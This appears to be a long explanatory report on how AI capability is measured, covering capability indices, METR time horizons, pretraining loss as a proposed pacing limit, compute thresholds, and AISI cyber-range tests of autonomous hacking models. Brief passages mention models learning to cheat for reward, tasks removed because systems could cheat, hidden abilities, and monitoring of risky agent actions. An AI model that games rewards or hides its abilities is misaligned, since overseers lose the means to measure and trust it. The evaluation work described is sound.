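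Part of the finding depends only on the order of the scores. OpenAI's o1-mini, the first record-setting reasoning model, scored 136.6 in September 2024. No non-reasoning model passed that level until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, more than five months later. So reasoning models did bring forward the date when AI reached that level on these tests. But the claim that general capability has since grown more than twice as fast holds only if each point on the index represents the same increase in capability, which nobody has shown.

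### Anthropic's internal index

In 2026 Anthropic began including its own version of the index in the reports it publishes with new models. This version uses Epoch AI's method but mostly different data. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page about the organisation, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak. A score of 160 on Anthropic's index may not represent the same level of capability as 160 on Epoch AI's.

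Anthropic published the results only as a graph, so outsiders had to read the values off it, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes. The first version also set the wrong model at 130. Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October. Epoch AI sets the June model at 130, but Anthropic used the October model, which scores 134.3 in Epoch AI's data. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, the mistake would have stretched a 15.7-point gap to 20 points and made every difference between models look about 27% larger. Anthropic corrected the error in its next report. Readers can still use the graph to compare Anthropic's models with one another on the company's own mix of tests, but outsiders can't check the scores without the internal results.

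## Can ability be measured by how long a task takes people?

A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index, so a buyer who hears that a new model scores five points higher doesn't know what more it can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures ability in hours of human work. A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes in half its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. It partly meets the demand of Voudouris and colleagues that testers establish a task's difficulty without using the systems' results, because it bases difficulty on how long people take.

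### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks that a program could score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out a certain type of file from four file names, took people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing share trades by a factor of 30 took eight hours.

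Next they paid skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The geometric mean of 2 and 8 hours is 4, while their ordinary average is 5, so one slow person has less influence. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

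P = σ(α(log h − log t)).

P is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the system's horizon and α is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracketed term is zero, so P is 50%.

Suppose a system has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length:

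| Task length | Distance from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 doublings shorter | 92% |
| 2 hours | 2 doublings shorter | 77% |
| 8 hours | None | 50% |
| 32 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. This system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.6 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of about two and a half minutes, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

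A horizon of 8 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system can work alone. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The even chance of success at the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A customer whose agent fails a task may therefore gain little by running it again.

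### The record since 2019

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in early 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR revised the task set in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a system could easily cheat. The horizons moved, though mostly within their old intervals:

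| Model | Original 170 tasks (95% interval) | Revised 228 tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |

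METR calculates these intervals by resampling the tasks and attempts thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap a good deal, but the order of the two models is more certain than the overlap suggests, because if METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon would be too long. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend more than any single horizon.

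A month later the revised set was already close to its limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November METR reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours and that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

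### Joining different task sets

The measured rate of progress depends on the tasks used. For models released since 2023, the original set gave a doubling time of 165 days and the revised set gave 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the revised set, so the line from 2019 to 2026 joins old estimates for those models to new estimates for later ones.

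METR replies that the joined line gives the same doubling time as the original set alone, 196 days, and that 131 days lies within the original set's interval for models since 2023. METR also points out that the two sets share many tasks, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent sets would be.

The move to a third set of tasks in November makes the problem worse. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months would have taken the best models to almost 70 hours by November, well above the 27 that METR reported. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to explain most of the mismatch, but an hour on the new tasks may also be harder for AI systems than an hour on the old ones. For both reasons, a buyer shouldn't treat the difference between the two figures as a measure of progress.

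### Whose working time?

The people METR timed were new to the code they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor eight hours could therefore take a maintainer half an hour to an hour and a half. The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so METR tells readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

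The choice of people to time need not affect comparisons between systems. If maintainers were ten times as fast as contractors on every task, using the maintainers' times would make every horizon a tenth as long but would not change the models' ranking or the doubling time.

Errors that differ from task to task are more troublesome. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Some tasks probably rank among the longest only because someone overestimated their length, which would make the best models' horizons too long. METR's rough correction shortens those horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

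Leaving out people who failed has the opposite effect, because many of them would have needed longer than those who succeeded. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The estimated doubling time could still be wrong if METR's strongest people did the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

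### Too few long tasks

Of the 228 tasks in the revised set, METR expected 31 to take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. None was longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours at least some of the time, by Cotra's count. When a system can do most of the longest tasks, the data no longer show where its success rate falls to 50%. The answer then depends heavily on the fitted curve and on a handful of tasks, as METR's own checks on Opus 4.6 show:

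| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Treating every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |

The second row is strange because better results produce a shorter 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the S-shaped curve can fit those failures only with a gentle slope, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon gets shorter while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

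The drop in the last row comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of work, and that a few tasks can change a time horizon a lot.

Other curves would also be reasonable. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If so, an agent with an 8-hour 50% horizon would complete 6% of 32-hour tasks, rather than the 23% given by the curve in the earlier example, and its 80% horizon would be 2.6 hours instead of 1.6. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve shorten recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. It says that such changes generally stay within the published intervals, and that the choice of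 tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

Adding longer tasks would help, but Cotra doubts that the idea still works for tasks that take several weeks. Unlike debugging one failing test, a month-long project can often be split into parts that different people do at the same time, so it may be closer to a collection of shorter tasks. METR already applies this reasoning to simple cases by counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most large projects can be split up like this, a system that reliably did two-week tasks could make progress on much longer ones, and a horizon of a year would mean little. Cotra thinks large projects probably can't be fully divided, because the people working on them benefit from understanding the whole project.

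### Tidy tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's horizon tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading, saying that its tasks are much cleaner than paid work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can score.

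METR has also measured some of the difference. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

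METR's November update included more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result can naturally be expressed in hours.

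Figures from real work look much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

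Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that charts based on METR's measure badly overstate what AI can do in practice. At 80% success, Naam puts the projected horizon at 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times that inside Google. But the projected horizons come from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and this conversion seems to give figures that are too high. For the best models on 1 September, it gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, about as long as the 50% horizon METR measured in November.

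Part of the remaining gap could come from whose time each organisation counts. If OpenAI's two to four hours are for researchers who know the code, they are closer to maintainer hours than to contractor hours. Dividing METR's 27 hours by 5 to 18 to convert contractor hours to maintainer hours gives 1.5 to 5.4 hours, in line with OpenAI's result. That factor comes from a small set of repairs to METR's software, so it can't settle the matter, but it shows that both figures could be right. The lower figure is more useful for a manager deciding what to delegate to an agent.

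### Are the steps equal?

After METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, its time horizon estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. If every extra minute represented the same gain in ability, this 426-minute gap would be more than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is 431 minutes, and the gap shrinks by about two-thirds.

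METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step. The move from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. This comparison is more plausible, but it assumes that every doubling is equally hard.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for the systems and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method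 did. Nobody knows whether the curve flattens again, or steepens, above 30 hours.

Hours have a true zero, so one time horizon can be twice as long as another, but the system with the longer horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. The same doubt applies to claims that progress sped up in 2024, whether they are based on time horizons or on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The order of the systems is more reliable than the hours assigned to them. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the values on METR's chart, so the chart is a good summary of how well systems do on this set of tasks, even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

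### Beyond software

A horizon is useful only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. This holds well for METR's software tasks. But AI systems can quickly do some things that would take people a very long time, and they have struggled with simple spatial puzzles that people solve at a glance. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on tasks about understanding videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite another study that found the same across a broad range of economically useful work. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

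Suppose the company's models A and B had horizons of 5 and 12 hours on the same tasks, with the same software around them. The company would have good evidence that B is better at self-contained software work if a task-by-task comparison showed that B's lead was not just chance. It could not conclude that B is 2.4 times as capable, or that B is better at finding contradictions in contracts.

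## Can prediction error or training compute serve as a common yardstick?

Benchmarks, capability indices and time horizons all depend on tasks that someone chooses, and those tasks soon become too easy for the best models. Measuring how well a model predicts text, or how much computation its developer used to train it, avoids this problem.

### Loss and perplexity

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. In later training, much of it reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results, such as programs that work. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text at the end of pretraining.

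To calculate the loss, a tester runs the model on text that was not in its training data. At each point the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the four values are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss is 0.83. Most of the loss comes from the last token, which the model gave a probability of only 0.1.

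Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 2.3, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that OpenAI's published figures, which the company calls log-perplexity, also use natural logarithms. A loss of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and a loss of 0.76 to about 2.1.

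Loss also measures compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a program using the model's predictions can store each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so better predictions make smaller files. A model with a loss of 0.76 could store a text in about 23% less space than one with a loss of 0.99, not counting the space the model takes up.

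### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data, which is one simple process. For example, to predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a model has to recall the answer or do the multiplication. Similarly, understanding what an unfamiliar program does helps a model predict its next line.

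Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of the models' training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI had already tested GPT-4.5 on internal code to avoid contamination.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard.

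*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure that Pachocki concedes. Figures from different developers are hard to compare. Loss has no direct link to tests that a developer could use to decide what to do. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

It is hard to judge the size of an improvement without knowing the lowest possible loss. No model can reach a loss of zero on real code, because nobody could always predict details such as what a programmer will name a variable. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3.

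Even with a known floor, equal falls in loss need not bring equal gains in ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer choosing a limit would have the same difficulty, because it could measure precisely whether a model had crossed 0.70 and still not know whether 0.70 was a sensible limit.

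### The sudden fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two joined straight lines to the published loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

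This could mean that OpenAI has become much faster at improving pretraining, perhaps with help from its own AI systems. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with spare computing power available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep line is partly a recovery from an unusually flat period, and the rate should drop once OpenAI has caught up. gw does not claim to be certain, but criticises METR for leaving this explanation out.

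Some of the bend could also come from the way OpenAI measured loss, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small. Recent models have also trained more heavily on code, so their loss on code could have fallen faster than their loss on other text.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against that last explanation. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the three results correlated strongly. But the models were not OpenAI's, and results on individual datasets did not always agree as closely.

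More data could help separate these explanations. If OpenAI published its models' losses on ordinary prose, readers could see whether the bend is specific to code. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show whether OpenAI had found better methods or just used more compute. Cotra has urged other companies to publish their figures. If several developers' figures showed a bend in the same months, it would be hard to attribute to OpenAI's own delays.

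The timing of the bend is also puzzling, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration of its capability index to April 2024, almost two years earlier. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, even though OpenAI's models improved greatly on nearly every benchmark in that period.

To explain why the indices show no matching break in 2026, METR suggests in a research note that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll: *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Benchmark scores depend on how much a model gains from reasoning at length before it answers, while loss is measured without such reasoning. METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

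### What later training adds

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits.

The first is that loss is blind to reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these figures:

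| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal losses, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models, where three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, though that gap would probably be smaller on an index with fewer tests of mathematics and programming.

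Ivanov estimated how much of AI models' progress does not show up in their loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. Of two models with equal loss released a year apart, the later one scored 6.9 points higher on average (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress would have continued even if loss had stayed fixed.

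Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading commercial models. If it does, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Under such a limit, developers would probably move people and computers from pretraining to later training, which could then improve faster than it did in these data.

That shift towards reinforcement learning is another of Kaplan's drawbacks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so the model may learn to cheat to get the reward, and a limit that pushes developers towards this method could make their models more dangerous. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that developers could use the time to find better training methods.

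### Gaming a limit

Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers could change the figure without changing what a model can do, for example through the mix of training data or the format of the test. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the extreme example of a model trained never to write the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Its loss on any text containing that letter would be infinite, because −log 0 is infinite.

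A smaller distortion would be harder to notice. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z, and the model gives each a probability of one in a billion. Each adds about 20.7 to the total loss, which raises the average loss per token by about 0.2. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then have a measured loss of about 0.97, close to GPT-3.5's.

Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably catch blatant tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They are less sure about borderline cases. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could worsen its loss on single tokens.

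Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would build up a stock of unused discoveries during a pause if they could not train models below a certain loss but kept improving their methods. A company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the discoveries, could then advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. They still support Pachocki's current proposal, because it would provide more time and developers could amend it later. But they prefer other ways of slowing AI development, partly because later training alone may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

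### What a shared measurement would need

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. If OpenAI's code is more repetitive than Anthropic's, every model will have a lower loss on it. Finding out which company's model predicts better would require running both on the same text.

That text would have to be secret or newer than the training data of every model tested. It would also have to be varied, because a model that predicts one kind of text well may not predict another well. *Paloma* (Magnusson et al., 2023) therefore measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, from individual Reddit forums to individual programming languages. The choice of text matters particularly when comparing dangers, because a developer could remove most virology papers from a model's training data and hardly change its loss on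 computer code.

The comparison would also need a correction for how models split text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 60-character line of code, so −log p adds up to 12 for each. If one splits the line into 15 tokens and the other into 12, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. That difference is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's models of 2026, even though the two models in the example predict the line equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives 0.20 for both.

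OpenAI's curve may need this correction because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not account for the change. GPT-4o's method has about twice as many possible tokens, so it usually needs fewer of them to cover a text. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it is relative to GPT-4.

Ivanov's study shows that such a measurement can be done. It used text that postdates the training data of all 19 models and corrected for differences in how the models split text into tokens. Ivanov published the code but, for copyright reasons, not the text, which is available on request.

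Anyone can run an open-weight model, but an outside party would need access to the pretrained versions of the leading commercial models, which customers never see. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily put together a shared dataset. Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle, because competitors can judge from loss figures how far a company has got, as Pachocki acknowledges. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers. Developers might still agree to release their loss on shared text, because this single number reveals nothing directly about how they achieved it.

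### Training compute

Laws already use a cruder yardstick, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Lawmakers chose compute largely because it is easy to apply. A developer can estimate it before training begins, as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the European threshold and under the Californian one. Nobody has to agree on a test, and a developer can't lower the figure by making a model perform worse on one. The total can also include later training, as it does in California's law.

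Training compute counts the operations used to train a model, but developers keep getting more capability from each operation. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, matching a 2024 model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

Loss does reflect such gains in efficiency, so Tenobrus, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers it a much better basis for limits than compute alone, while doubting that it is exactly the right measure. Compute remains useful for deciding which developers have to test their models at all, since setting the threshold too low only leads to some unnecessary testing of harmless models, though setting it too high could let a dangerous model go untested.

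## What do tests of dangerous capabilities show?

Regulators can use training compute to decide which models need testing for danger, but the tests have to examine what a model can do. Testers begin with a harm, such as criminals shutting down a hospital's computers. Experts help them work out which abilities the harm requires and which of them most would-be attackers lack. The testers then write proxy tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, that require the same abilities but hurt nobody. Before running the tests, they decide what result would count as dangerous (the threshold) and what to do if the model reaches it.

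Before running more expensive tests, developers often compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they already consider safe to release, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, it probably needs no further testing for biological danger. If it scores higher, the company can test for a particular ability that attackers lack, such as practical laboratory skill, or simulate a large part of an attack from start to finish. The company with models A and B couldn't stop at the benchmark comparison when assessing computer crime, because its new model seems to be the better programmer.

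### Ruling a danger in or out

Someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, and someone who has swum the Channel obviously can. Someone who can swim 20 lengths might or might not manage it. Dangerous-capability tests follow the same logic:

| Test | If the system fails | If the system succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| An easy step that the harm requires | Rules the danger out, if the testers got the system's best performance | Shows little, because the harder steps remain |
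| A close simulation of the whole harm | Shows little, because another setup or an easier route might work | Rules the danger in, under the conditions simulated |

Once models can do the easy steps, testers can no longer use those steps to rule a danger out. Their results may then be inconclusive, as OpenAI's were in August 2026 for Astra, a model it was still developing. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its safety framework, though it had not shown that Astra was at that level either. It tightened security around the model, paused internal work that did not meet the new controls, and began checking for risky actions whenever Astra worked as an agent. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, OpenAI would have lost some time and money through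 these precautions, but wrongly assuming that Astra was below Critical could have allowed a dangerous model to act unchecked on real networks.

### Cyber ranges

The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still uses them, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that they are too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced systems. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself.

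On a range, a model has to complete many steps in sequence. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the attack 19% of the time. At 99%, it completes the attack 72% of the time. Real agents can often retry a failed step, but the example shows how a small gain in reliability can cause a sudden jump in results on a range.

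In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI had deliberately left a way in. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. It took five months to build, with help from a security firm, and AISI expected it to remain difficult for much longer than it did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

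| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 76% to 100% for its true success rate. That is ample evidence that the model can succeed under the test conditions. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the models also carried out original security research and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

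AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability, but it can't show the first because it is a single simulated network.

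The test conditions limit what can be concluded from the results. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so nobody knows whether the models would have been caught on a live network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started like an attacker who already has a foothold, so the results don't show how often they would have broken in from outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

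AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which was right for measuring capability but means that the success rate does not apply to an ordinary customer using the public product. Other test conditions could have made the task harder or easier. For example, the models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI considers the result a lower bound on the models' capability.

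Zero Energy clearly distinguishes the Astra models from Sol, but success rates on it no longer distinguish the two Astra models from each other. The newer Astra was 2.8 times as fast and cost less than half as much, which matters to an attacker with a limited budget. Thesis9 notes that AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the size of the advance since April is unknown. AISI has not yet run other developers' models on Zero Energy, so the result doesn't show whether Astra is better at hacking than Anthropic's or Google's best models.

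A test with tasks of varying difficulty makes it easier to compare systems. On FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges based on real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither solved any in the hardest group. Scores also depend on which targets the testers chose. Taken alone, Astra's 38% here might suggest a mediocre hacker, and its perfect record on Zero Energy an unstoppable one.

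### Why failure proves little

Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different prompting. A small change in the model can also affect the results. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that, in AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The success rate on The Last Ones rose from three in ten to six in ten, but a difference that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally capable.

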